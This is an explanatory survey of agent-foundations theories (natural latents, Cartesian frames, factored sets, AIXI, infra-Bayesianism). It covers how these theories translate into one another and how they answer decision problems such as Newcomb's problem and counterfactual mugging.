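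Demski notes that some variables have no condensation that is even close to perfect. One example is the umbrella situation when all four worlds are equally likely and the given variables are weather, carrying and matching. Any two are independent, so no two share information that a common latent could hold. Yet all three together contain only two bits, because any two determine the third. Storing them separately takes three bits, and any other arrangement requires more bits than necessary to answer some question about only one or two of the variables.

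If condensations are only nearly perfect, some information can leak from one concept into its neighbours. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives the example of a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability at each step. Two people might each summarize the walk by dividing it into ever shorter intervals and recording the position at each dividing point, but choose different points. Their latents then don't match one to one, though a few of one person's records are enough to predict each of the other's fairly well. Eisenstat defines an "almost perfect" condensation by three conditions, one of which limits how many latents there can be. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a low cost implies the other two. The converse needs an extra assumption, so good concepts alone haven't been shown to guarantee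 low-cost answers.

### Where the guarantee could fail

Everything above depends on how someone divided the data into observables. Suppose we divide the content of the two accurate street reports differently, with the weather as one observable and both writers' choices of pen or pencil as the other. These observables are independent, so their only natural latent is a constant. Now let the first observable be the weather and the first writer's choice, and the second be both writers' choices. The natural latent is then the first writer's choice, which was private noise in the original division. These two divisions and the original all contain the same information. Garrabrant raises a more general version of this worry by denying that variables are real beyond their information content.

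Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agents can agree on some division. They usually picture observables that are far apart in space or time, which leaves much less room for arbitrary choices. For example, in a container of gas at equilibrium, we can determine the temperature from any reasonably large chunk, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent however we cut the gas into such chunks.

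This reply works less well for data without an obvious layout. Kirchner used the effort needed to answer questions to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, treating each position in a passage as a given variable. On the openings of children's stories, some methods found concepts that several positions shared, such as whether the story begins with "once upon a time there was a". On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suggests that position was the wrong way to divide ordinary text and that grammatical units might work better; he doesn't conclude that such text has no shared concepts. Demski explains that Eisenstat calls his variables "given" rather than "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them.

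The agreement between Alice and Bob can also be fragile, because it depends on their models making the same predictions. Alice knows from her model that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. The proof can apply this equality to Bob's latent only because his model gives the observables the same probabilities. The error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences between the two models' predictions.

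Suppose both reports quote a random message 10,000 bits long. Alice is certain they always quote the same one. Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that the two messages are unrelated, and his latent is the common message, if there is one. This small disagreement about a rare event produces a large error. In Bob's model, his latent leaves an average of 100 bits of uncertainty about the message in the first report, while Alice's model has no error.

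This number exaggerates the practical damage. Bob's latent still gives the right message 99% of the time, but entropy counts every bit of a long message that he can't recover. Wentworth and Lorell also allow the agents to disagree about any observables they don't use for the translation, so a professional forecaster and an amateur could share the concept of rain and still predict tomorrow's weather very differently. But if they disagree about how often the two reports match, the theorem no longer guarantees a translation.

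A third objection is that neural networks might have similar concepts because they learn from similar data. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the candidate meanings in mind. They also cite research suggesting that neural networks contain many concepts humans can recognise, and that different modern networks largely learn the same internal representations. But many of these networks learn from similar text and images, much of it made by people, and a system with very different experience might not develop the same concepts.

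The theory partly assumes shared data, since it begins with agents who make the same predictions. According to the theory, certain parts of their models must then correspond, even if the models work differently inside. Redundancy also gives some reason to expect convergence without shared data. For example, someone who reads only the first street report and someone who reads only the second can both work out whether it rained.

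An agent that can work something out won't necessarily use it as a concept. Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that it will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the observables are connected, so a system with limited capacity that predicts some observables from others will tend to represent it. The existing evidence from neural networks can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of similar data. Kirchner proposes extracting concepts twice, from different random starting points, and checking whether the results match. This would test the agreement that condensation predicts, but both runs would use the same data. Testing whether similar data explains the agreement would require systems that learned about the same things from different sources.

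## Which of these objects can be translated into each other, and what is lost?

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can translate another agent's concepts into its own. We can ask the same question about theories of agents, for example whether a Cartesian frame contains everything used in a theory of histories.

An encoding is a rule that turns each object of one kind into an object of another kind. Encodings are easy to find. For example, we could write a frame as a string of digits and later recover the frame from it, but doing arithmetic on the digits would teach us nothing about control or observation. A faithful translation is an encoding that also preserves relations, so that a relation holds between two things in the first theory exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their counterparts in the second. Theorems about those relations then carry over.

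*Factored space models* contains an example of a translation that loses structure. We can encode any distribution over a finite set as a factored set with a single factor, the question of which element is actual. Every nontrivial question then depends on that factor, so no two such questions are orthogonal and none comes before another.

The paper's conversion of causal graphs into factored spaces is faithful, because it preserves the graph's independences and order. It also matches distributions one to one. For the graph with an arrow from weather to carrying, three numbers fix a distribution: the chance of rain, the chance of carrying in rain and the chance of carrying in sun. These numbers also fix the probabilities of the three factors: the weather, the person's response to rain and the person's response to sun.

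Even this translation from graph to factored space adds assumptions. Each element of the factored space records what the person would have done in the other weather, and the factors make the two responses independent. If half of all people always carry an umbrella and the other half never do, then what someone would do in rain reveals what they would do in sun. The factored space excludes this case, which the graph allows.

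### Histories as frames

In slides from October 2020, Garrabrant lists Hutter's model of an agent as one of the "conceptual parents" of Cartesian frames, along with game theory and Pearl's work on causality. To turn a theory of histories into a frame, we take policies as rows and deterministic environments as columns. Each cell contains the history that the policy and environment produce together.

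In the seen-weather version, the person waits, sees the weather and then decides. Four policies and two environments give this matrix:

| | Rainy environment | Sunny environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | wait; rain, 0; carry; rain, 0.8 | wait; sun, 0; carry; sun, 0.8 |
| Never carry | wait; rain, 0; leave; rain, 0 | wait; sun, 0; leave; sun, 1 |
| Carry only in rain | wait; rain, 0; carry; rain, 0.8 | wait; sun, 0; leave; sun, 1 |
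| Carry only in sun | wait; rain, 0; leave; rain, 0 | wait; sun, 0; carry; sun, 0.8 |

This is the seen-weather frame with longer names for the four worlds. The person still controls whether they carry the umbrella and still observes the weather.

The frame no longer marks which parts of a history are actions and which are percepts, since its rows are only ways the agent can choose to be. Calling whatever the agent controls an action and whatever it observes a percept does not recover the labels here. The person's final reward, which is part of a percept, is 0.8 if they carry the umbrella and never 0.8 if they leave it, so they control whether it is 0.8. No agent can observe what it controls, so the frame counts this part of the percept as controlled and not as observed.

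In a frame, only the names "agent" and "environment" show which side makes the choices. If we swap the matrix's rows and columns, the weather becomes an agent with two options, and the person's four policies become its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result the dual of the frame. A theory of histories is less symmetrical, because only one side receives rewards.

The frame also loses the probabilities, and with them AIXI's theorems about learning, which depend on the weights of the environments. We can't always repair this by writing a probability next to each column, because the choice of columns is itself ambiguous. Suppose that in the unseen-weather version the chance of rain is 0.5 whatever the person does. We could describe this as an even mixture of one environment where it always rains and one where it never does. We could also mix an environment where it rains only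 if the person carries the umbrella with one where it rains only if they leave it. Every history has the same probability in both mixtures, but the second one gives a different frame:

| | Rain only if carried | Rain only if left |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| Leave | sun, no umbrella | rain, no umbrella |

Each column here fixes whether the umbrella matches the weather, whereas each column of the usual frame fixes the weather itself, and no morphism connects the two frames in either direction. The probabilities of histories don't determine what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, so whoever makes the translation has to decide. We faced the same decision when we chose whether to use weather or matching as the factor alongside carrying.

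Not every frame comes from a theory of histories. If we delete the row "carry only in sun", we still have a frame. But in a theory of histories every function from histories to actions is a policy, so the deleted row would have to be there.

Replacing each history with one of the four worlds is a further translation, from detailed worlds to coarser ones. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it preserves morphisms, because the same pair of functions still works after we relabel the cells. It also preserves control and observation of any property that the coarser worlds still record. The coarser frame may contain observations that the detailed one lacks, as happens when we stop recording which policy the person adopted.

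### Random variables as partitions

A random variable becomes a partition once we ignore the names of its values, so swapping the labels "wet" and "dry" leaves the partition unchanged. This translation preserves which variables determine which others. Garrabrant calls one partition finer than another if any two elements that share a part in the first also share a part in the second. X determines Y exactly when X's partition is finer than Y's, or the same. The translation loses the values, so we can no longer rank them or do arithmetic with them. The payoffs in the umbrella example give three parts, one for each of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the partition doesn't show which part is best.

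Exact redundancy, one of the two conditions for a natural latent, concerns only partitions. The latent's partition must be the same as each observable's or coarser. The two accurate street reports from earlier, each in pen or pencil, have eight possible outcomes. To find the finest redundant latent, we link any two outcomes that agree on the first report or agree on the second. These links let us change either writer's pen to a pencil while keeping the other report fixed. No chain of links changes the weather, so the outcomes fall into two groups, rain and sun.

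This translation uses probabilities only to decide which outcomes are possible. Wentworth and Lorell require the two observables to agree about the latent only with probability 1, so we first have to remove outcomes with probability 0. The translation is fragile because it ignores how likely the remaining outcomes are. If each writer sometimes makes a mistake, whether 1% or 40% of the time, the links connect every outcome to every other, and only a constant is redundant. Partitions can't express how nearly a report determines the weather, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits.

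Mediation, the other condition, can't be determined from partitions alone. If each writer flips a coin to choose between pen and pencil, the weather mediates between the reports. If the second writer usually copies the first one's choice, the weather doesn't. All eight outcomes are possible in both cases, so the partitions are identical. A probability distribution would distinguish the two cases.

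A factorization can also determine whether two writers' reports are orthogonal given the weather. Suppose the factors are the weather, the first writer's choice and the second writer's choice. Given the weather, each report depends only on its own writer's choice, so the reports are orthogonal. If we replace the third factor with whether the writers made the same choice, the second report depends on both this new factor and the first writer's choice, so the reports are no longer orthogonal.

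With orthogonality in place of independence, we can prove the central theorem about natural latents without any probabilities:

1. Let Λ be a partition given which X₁ and X₂ are orthogonal, and let Λ′ be a redundant one, so that X₁ and X₂ each determine it.
2. Pick any part of Λ. Within that part, the factors that settle X₁ also settle Λ′, so the conditional factor history of Λ′ lies inside that of X₁. For the same reason, it lies inside that of X₂.
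3. Those two factor histories have nothing in common, so the conditional factor history of Λ′ is empty, and Λ′ has the same answer throughout the part.
4. Anyone who knows Λ therefore knows Λ′.

In this version, Alice and Bob only have to agree on which combinations of observations are possible, not on their probabilities. But the theorem then has no approximate form, which is the form that matters when reports contain mistakes.

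As the four equally likely umbrella worlds showed, a factored set can't always preserve every independence in a distribution. *Factored space models* gives the example of a message encrypted with random bits. Each encrypted bit is 0 if the message bit and the random bit are equal, and 1 if they differ. The message is independent of the random bits and of the encrypted text, but the two together reveal it completely. In a factored set, a question that shares no factor with either of two other questions can't share a factor with the pair. The encrypted text therefore has to count as depending on the message, although the two are statistically independent.

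### Frames as factored sets

To turn a frame into a factored set, we take the cells of its matrix as elements. The two factors partition the cells by row and by column. A further partition groups the cells by the world they contain. This partition replaces the frame's central function, which Garrabrant had come to regard as derived.

The translation preserves the difference between the two versions as a difference in time order. The unseen-weather frame has four cells. The weather depends only on the column and carrying only on the row, so the two are orthogonal. The seen-weather frame has eight cells, and each world appears in two of them. The weather still depends only on the column, but carrying depends on both the row and the column, so the weather comes strictly before carrying.

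We can't define control in terms of factor histories. In the seen-weather version, carrying and getting wet both depend on the row and the column, so they have the same factor history. But the person controls only carrying, because no policy makes them wet in the sun. To identify control, we have to go back to the cells and look for rows that ensure or prevent the property. Recording which factor is the agent's gives a complete encoding of any frame with at least two rows and two columns. The encoding omits an agent with only one option, because a factor must have at least two parts.

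The causal graph with an arrow from weather to carrying translates into the same eight elements, since a person's response to rain and response to sun together make up one of the four policies. But the graph's translation treats the two responses as separate factors, while the frame's treats the whole policy as one factor. Specifying a distribution in which the frame's two factors are independent therefore takes four numbers, three for the policies and one for the weather, while the graph's three independent factors need only one number each. Only the frame's translation allows for a population in which half the people always carry an umbrella and half never do.

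Subagents translate more neatly. Garrabrant gave several definitions of a subagent for frames, and the shortest uses a frame called ⊥, in which the agent picks a world and the environment has only one option. A morphism from a frame C to ⊥ amounts to choosing a column of C and reading off the world that each row gives. C's agent is a subagent of D's agent if every such morphism equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. C's agent can then affect the world only through the options of D's agent.

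For factored sets, Garrabrant restated this to Filan as "D screens off C from the world". C, D and the world are now partitions, and C must be orthogonal to the world given D. His example was a large team that affects the world only through an official channel. Someone who knows the channel's output would learn nothing more about the world from the team's internal discussions.

Suppose Alice and Bob share an umbrella and carry it if at least one of them wants to, regardless of the weather. The factors are what Alice wants, what Bob wants and the weather. C is what Alice wants, D is whether they carry the umbrella, and the world consists of the weather and whether they carry the umbrella. If we know they are carrying it, what Alice wants depends on both wishes, while what remains unknown about the world depends only on the weather. The two sets of factors don't overlap, so Alice is a subagent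 of the pair.

However, orthogonality is symmetric. If D screens off Alice from the world, it also screens off the world from Alice, so by this definition the world is as much a subagent of the pair as Alice is. The definition for frames can't be reversed, because C is a frame and the world is a set over which the frames are defined. Garrabrant told Filan that the translation may lose something here.

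Filan asked whether restricting which partitions count as agents could restore the asymmetry. Garrabrant thought it could but saw no good reason to add a restriction, since he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. Without one, any question whose answer follows from the answer to D is a subagent of D. For example, "is it raining?" is a subagent of "which world is this?".

### First-person and third-person hypotheses

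Infra-Bayesians also translate between forms of hypothesis within their own theory. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's policy or action as an input, while a third-person hypothesis takes no such input and describes a world that includes the agent. Either kind can be static, covering all of time at once, or dynamic, covering one step at a time.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | For each policy, a belief about the whole history | For each state and action, a belief about the next observation and state |
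| Third-person | A belief about the whole history of the world | For each state, a belief about the next state |

The dynamic forms also include a belief about the starting state. All these beliefs can be credal sets or the more general infradistributions. The laws described earlier are first-person and static.

To go from dynamic to static, we only have to apply the one-step rule repeatedly. A distribution over histories gives a one-step rule only if the next state depends only on the present one. If it depends on anything else, we can add the missing information to the state. In the extreme case, the state contains a hidden "destiny", a complete list of what will happen, and each step reveals the next item.

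We turn a first-person hypothesis into a third-person one by combining it with complete ignorance about which policy the agent will follow. To translate back, we need a way to determine the agent's policy from the state of the world. We then update on each policy in turn, counting the probability of every other policy as if it led to the best possible outcome, with a value of 1. Infra-Bayesianism treats missing probability this way, as a contradiction.

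The return trip goes wrong if the third-person belief predicts the agent's choice. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 in the unseen-weather version, so carrying the umbrella is really worth 0.8 and leaving it 0.7. Suppose also that the belief is a single distribution in which the person carries the umbrella with probability 0.9. The translation then gives these values:

- Carrying: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82
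- Leaving: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97

The person leaves the umbrella at home only because they were unlikely to do so. A credal set avoids this if it contains one distribution in which the person certainly carries the umbrella and another in which they certainly leave it, both with a 0.3 chance of rain. The worst case is then 0.8 for carrying and 0.7 for leaving. In general, a third-person belief can be translated into first-person form and back without change only if it describes what would happen under each policy and leaves completely open which policy the agent will follow.

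### Turning a predictor into an ordinary environment

A first-person hypothesis can let the world depend on the agent's policy, not only on its past actions. Suppose a prankster foresees whether the person will carry an umbrella, and turns a hose on the path if and only if they will. If we count the hose as rain, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.8 and leaving it behind is worth 1. An ordinary environment can't describe this, because the water starts before the person acts.

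If we treat the prankster's decision as an unknown fact about the weather, we get the usual payoffs. Leaving the umbrella then has a worst case of 0, so a cautious person carries it, which is the wrong choice. Infra-Bayesians correct this by adding an imaginary state called Nirvana, which has the highest possible value. The agent enters it whenever it does something that the prankster didn't foresee:

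| | Rain (he foresaw carrying) | Sun (he foresaw leaving) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0.8 | Nirvana, 1 | 0.8 |
| Leave | Nirvana, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is now an ordinary environment that reacts only to actions, and the person correctly leaves the umbrella at home. An agent that plans for the worst case never relies on reaching Nirvana, which only stops wrong predictions from counting against a policy. Infra-Bayesians prove that this trick leaves the value of every policy unchanged for hypotheses in which the agent's choices matter only by making some histories impossible.

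Other hypotheses depend on the policy in ways that the agent may never be able to expose. Suppose the prankster decides whether to use the hose by predicting what the person would do if a neighbour warned them of hail. The neighbour gives this warning on one day in a hundred. If the translation allows the prankster to be wrong, the person can prove it only on those days, but the mistake affects his use of the hose every day. The chance of reaching Nirvana is too small to make up for the harm.

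For credal sets, we can state exactly when there is no such problem. Give Nirvana a value of 1, and let x be the highest value of any ordinary outcome. The translation preserves values if, for every possible misprediction,

chance that the agent's behaviour exposes it ≥ x × change it makes to the probabilities of histories

where the change is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the hail example, the chance is 0.01 and the change is 1, so ordinary outcomes can be worth at most a hundredth as much as Nirvana. If Nirvana has infinite value, any positive chance is enough. The trick then fails only when the world depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of happening, as in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

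These results assume an agent that never dies or forgets. They don't cover how to find a first-person view in a world where the agent's memory can fail. Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses this problem only in part, because it also assumes that the agent can trust its memory.

### Frames as generalised models

Most of the translations into frames lose probabilities. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has worked out what is needed to restore them. His *Generalised models as a category* defines a kind of model with a list of features, the possible combinations of their values, and a probability for each combination.

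Armstrong compares a generalised model with a frame using three features: the agent's option, the environment's option and the resulting world. A combination has positive probability exactly when the frame assigns that world to the two options. The seen-weather frame has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations, of which eight are possible. We could give each of these eight a probability of 1/8, or choose probabilities that make rain less likely than sun. Many generalised models therefore lead to the same frame, and we recover the frame by recording only which combinations are possible.

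Armstrong argues that this translation covers morphisms as well as frames. Given a morphism and probabilities for the first frame, he constructs probabilities for the second that fit. But the construction fails for the morphism from the unseen-weather frame to the seen-weather frame, which turns "carry" into "always carry" and "leave" into "never carry". Nothing turns into "carry only in rain", so his formula gives that row a probability of zero in both columns, although his condition requires a positive number there. The construction therefore works only for morphisms that reach every row of the second frame. Many morphisms that show one agent to be stronger than another don't, because the stronger agent has extra options.

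### What each translation keeps and loses

| Translation | What survives | What is lost or added |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph to factored set | Independences and order among the graph's variables | Adds independence between responses to different situations |
| Histories to frame | Policies and the histories they lead to | Probabilities, and the labels for actions and percepts; someone must choose the columns |
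| Detailed worlds to coarse worlds, within frames | Morphisms, and control over properties still recorded | Differences between options; new observations can appear |
| Random variables to partitions | Which variables determine which, and exact redundancy | Names, numerical values, probabilities, mediation and near-redundancy |
| Distribution to factored set | Independences that come from separate factors | Exact probabilities, and independences that are coincidences |
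| Frame to factored set | All the cells, and a time order | Control as a basic notion, the direction of the subagent relation, and agents with one option |
| Third-person to first-person hypothesis | What happens under each policy | Predictions about the agent's own choice, which distort the values |
| Predictor to ordinary environment with Nirvana | The value of each policy, if the agent is likely enough to expose wrong predictions | Dependence on choices in situations that are too unlikely |
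| Generalised model to frame | Which world follows from each pair of options | Probabilities |

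## Do the different starting objects express different pictures of what an agent is?

Most of these translations lose something, but that doesn't show that the two theories disagree, just as a street map that leaves out the hills doesn't imply that the ground is flat. Two theories express different pictures of an agent only if, after we translate a case from one into the other, they imply conflicting answers to the same question about it. If one theory implies no answer, the two don't conflict on that question.

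A word may also mean different things in the two theories. For example, a stone observes everything in the theory of Cartesian frames. Someone who says that a stone observes nothing means that it takes in no information, and a frame theorist can agree that it takes in none.

Even a real conflict between theories may be unrelated to their primitive objects. Two versions of AIXI that both start from histories can make different choices in the same situation because they use different programming languages. If changing some other part of a theory removes a conflict, the primitive object can't fully explain that conflict.

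### An agent that may never exist

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a meteor to the seen-weather version of the umbrella situation. It hits the earth before the person is born:

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella | meteor |
| Never carry | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella | meteor |
| Carry only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella | meteor |
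| Carry only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella | meteor |

The person no longer controls anything, but they can still ensure that they carry an umbrella if there is no meteor. They also count as observing whether the meteor strikes, although they never see it. If it strikes, every option leads to the same world, so a policy that responds to the meteor has the same result as one that ignores it. A person who can't see the weather would also count as observing the meteor, but not the rain.

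Garrabrant finds it counterintuitive that an agent should have no outputs just because it might not have existed. He notes that we could instead count whatever the agent can ensure as its output. We could also assume there is no meteor, which deletes the column and restores the person's control over the umbrella.

A theory of histories can't directly describe someone who is never born, because every history starts with the agent's action. The closest translation is a history that stops before the first percept, so the person's choice makes no difference, just as in the meteor column. In a physicalist theory, the universe never runs the person's source code, so the choice makes no difference there either. Finite factored sets and natural latents don't apply here, because neither theory includes a choice.

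The agreement extends to decisions, if we add probabilities and payoffs to the frame. Suppose the person can't see the weather and thinks two climates equally likely, a wet one with a 0.5 chance of rain and a dry one with a 0.1 chance. In the wet climate, there was also a 0.9 chance that a meteor would strike before the person was born. The meteor world is worth 0 whatever the person would have chosen. The chance that the climate is wet and the person exists is 0.05, and the chance that it is dry and they exist is 0.5. The two choices are then worth:

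- Carrying: 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44
- Leaving: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475

AIXI's value formula gives the same numbers if the wet environment stops before the first percept with probability 0.9. Someone who took their own existence for granted would weight each climate 0.5 and carry the umbrella, for a value of 0.8 rather than 0.7. Their choice differs from AIXI's only because their description leaves out the meteor.

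The theories conflict on whether never existing can be better than existing. If rewards can be negative, AIXI in its usual form can prefer dying early to living with constant loss. A selfish agent of the kind Kosoy and Appel originally defined can't, because of the monotonicity principle. But these answers don't follow from the choice of histories or programs as the starting object. If we read missing probability as ignorance, a stopped history no longer means death, and the 2025 revision of physicalism allows an agent to prefer that its own code not run.

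### A team and its members

The theory of frames treats Alice, Bob and their team each as an agent, and doesn't single out one as the real agent.

To apply AIXI, someone has to decide whether the history records only Alice's actions or both players' actions. To apply physicalism, someone has to supply a source code, which could be Alice's program or a joint program for the team. Neither theory determines which candidate to choose or implies that the other isn't an agent. Frames don't settle whether the world can be a subagent, but in the factored-set version it can be.

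The choice matters once agents have goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team does best if both players cooperate, while each player does better by defecting if the other's move is independent of theirs. Applying AIXI to the team can therefore yield a different move for Alice than applying it to Alice alone. The difference comes from applying one theory to two different agents, not from a conflict between theories.

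*Hierarchical Agency* asks for a formalism in which a team and its members are the same type of object. A formalism in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Frames meet it. But the objects must also represent intentionality, which is roughly having aims, and frames contain no aims. Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, finds the same gap across the fields that study collective behaviour, where no foundational theory predicts when a collection of parts will become a single agent with its own goals.

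### An agent that somebody has predicted

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box already holds $1 million if a predictor foresaw that the person would take it alone, and otherwise it is empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so leave with $1 million, while people who take both leave with $1,000.

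We can write the problem as a frame with a column for each state of the opaque box:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both is better in each column, and the person doesn't control whether the box is full. But if the predictor is never wrong, the worlds with $1,001,000 and $0 can't happen. We could instead use a frame with a single column, in which the predictor is right. Taking one box then gives $1 million and taking both gives $1,000, so the person controls whether the box is full. The theory of frames doesn't determine which frame to use or which boxes to take.

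The same ambiguity affects AIXI. If the percept is the amount of money received, a single environment can return $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and AIXI takes one box. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that the infra-Bayesian treatment is equivalent to this environment. If AIXI instead divides its weight between an environment with a full box and one with an empty box, it takes both. Repeated rounds would favour the single environment, because nobody leaves with $1,001,000. Wyeth, defending AIXI, suggests another reason to take one box. A predictor will usually have to simulate the agent, and an agent that can't tell whether it is in the simulation has to consider that its choice may fill the box.

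A physicalist can describe the prediction and the choice as two results of the same program. If the program returns "take one", the box is full and the person takes only that box, so a physicalist also takes one box.

In a factored set, a perfect prediction and the choice it predicts are the same partition, so neither comes first. Suppose instead that 70% of people take one box and the predictor is right 90% of the time for either choice. Whether the prediction is right is then independent of the choice. By the argument that put the weather before the umbrella, the choice comes strictly before the filling of the box, although the box is filled first in physical time. Garrabrant told Filan that the problem seems circular only because logical time and physical time run in different directions here. The theory doesn't include a rule for deciding which choice to make.

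AIXI and infra-Bayesianism conflict more clearly when the prediction is about what the agent would do in a different situation. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose there is only one round and the coin lands heads. AIXI keeps the $100, because paying can't bring any future reward. The infra-Bayesian agent judges its whole policy by the policy's value before the toss. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of not paying is worth $0, so the agent pays.

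The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't always agree with evidential decision theory. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. For an owner who has the letter, paying is good news, since it means there are no termites. But a policy of paying doesn't prevent termites, and it raises the average loss from $10,000 to $10,990 because the owner then gets a letter, and pays, 99% of the time.

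| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both | take one | take one |
| Termite letter | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

Kosoy said on AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism basically solves all paradoxes of this kind, and in 2022 that the resulting behaviour is more or less equivalent to functional decision theory. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever somebody runs or predicts it. Infra-Bayesianism still has trouble when the outcome depends on a situation with no chance of happening.

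These theories differ in what *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* calls the "supposition rule", which specifies what we imagine to be different when we compare two choices, what we hold fixed and what may change as a result. After heads, AIXI considers a different action and holds the past fixed, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers a different policy and lets the prediction change with it. Both use histories, so histories alone don't determine the rule. Ordinary AIXI and joint AIXI also share histories, but they disagree about whether to take an umbrella in the new town.

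| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person's choice matter if a meteor prevents their birth? | No in frames, AIXI and physicalism | Agreement |
| Can never existing be better than a life of loss? | Yes for AIXI with negative rewards; no in the original physicalism | Conflict, but other versions of each theory avoid it |
| Which is the agent, Alice or the team? | Either, in frames | Silence from AIXI and physicalism |
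| Should the person take one box or both? | One in infra-Bayesianism and physicalism; for AIXI, it depends on the environments | Agreement or conflict, depending on the translation; silence from the rest |
| Should the person pay after heads? | No for AIXI; yes in infra-Bayesianism | Conflict over the supposition rule |

### Four pictures, or one picture with gaps

Someone could still argue that the research programs disagree about what an agent is. In frames, an agent is something that chooses freely between options. In AIXI, it is a learner that exchanges signals with the world through a fixed interface. For Wentworth and Lorell, it is something that holds models, and for a physicalist, it is a running program.

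On this view, the test is too lenient towards theories that leave out a danger, because a machine that follows such a theory still has to act. AIXI can't represent a change to its own policy, so it acts as if no such change could happen. Critics imagine an AIXI-like robot that sees no harm in dropping an anvil on its own computer. Wyeth and Hutter wrote their paper on embeddedness to find out whether such failures can be proved, since most people had only asserted them.

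Wyeth replies that a small change to AIXI might be enough. If someone tampers with the machine, it will sometimes see itself take actions that aren't the best ones. It could learn from this that its surroundings affect how well its body obeys it. He points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from the physical world. If he is right, a machine could have the wrong picture of itself and still avoid destroying itself.

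Lightning that changes how a person makes decisions is a better example of conflicting pictures, because Orseau and Ring still count the result as the same agent, while Kosoy regards the agent as destroyed. But Orseau and Ring's utility function could give 0 to any tape that has changed, and a physicalist agent that only wants diamonds might accept being replaced by another program that makes them. The two theories differ on when an agent survives, but agents in both can still have reason to take the same precautions against lightning.

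### Could, should and would

Another explanation is that the research programs address different questions. Frames are about what an agent could do, AIXI and infra-Bayesianism are about what it should do, and Wentworth and Lorell study which concepts it would form. If so, we should expect each program to leave out what its question doesn't require.

Wentworth made a similar distinction in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (2019). Someone designing an agent needs one design with very strong properties, even if most other agents lack them, while a description of existing agents needs results that hold for a wide range of them, even if the results are weaker. His example is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It was a major step for designers, but bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical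 inductors. Wentworth suspected that many of his disagreements with Demski came from this difference in goals.

*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (MacDermott, 2023) calls the two kinds of theory normative and descriptive. MacDermott sums up the normative kind as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI" and includes infra-Bayesianism in it. His main example of the descriptive kind is Wentworth's work. The distinction helps explain why the research programs start from different primitives. A designer can often decide what the agent's actions, observations and boundary will be, but a descriptive theory has to define them because they aren't labelled in a physical system.

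A reader of MacDermott's essay cited a paper that treats describing agents as a much stronger form of the task of designing one, since a designer has to understand only one agent. MacDermott wasn't convinced. He compared designing an agent to writing a perfect chess program, and describing agents to summarising how an arbitrary program plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules of chess.

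But the programs overlap more than this explanation suggests. Garrabrant intends frames to replace the standard model, used by AIXI, in which an agent exchanges signals with an environment. He wouldn't need to replace it if the two only answered different questions. Wentworth also acknowledges that people who design agents and people who describe them share many problems, including the lack of a sharp boundary between agent and world.

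In *Coherent Care*, Demski challenges the explanation using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it foresees that the person would leave the small box behind even after seeing that the large one is empty. If the person sees that the large box is empty, causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking the small box, since some money is better than none. Updateless decision theory, which chooses the best policy according to the person's original beliefs, recommends leaving the small box, because people with that policy find the large box full.

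As Demski understands him, Daniel Herrmann, who co-wrote Cartesian frames with Garrabrant, thinks the theories are answers to different questions, namely which action is best now and which policy is best overall. Wyeth draws a similar distinction between theories of actions, policies and agents. Demski replies that we can compare the decision procedures by running each on the same problem. The problem may use the procedure more than once, for instance when the predictor asks what the procedure would do with an empty box. The procedure that would leave the small box earns more, so it does better by a shared standard.

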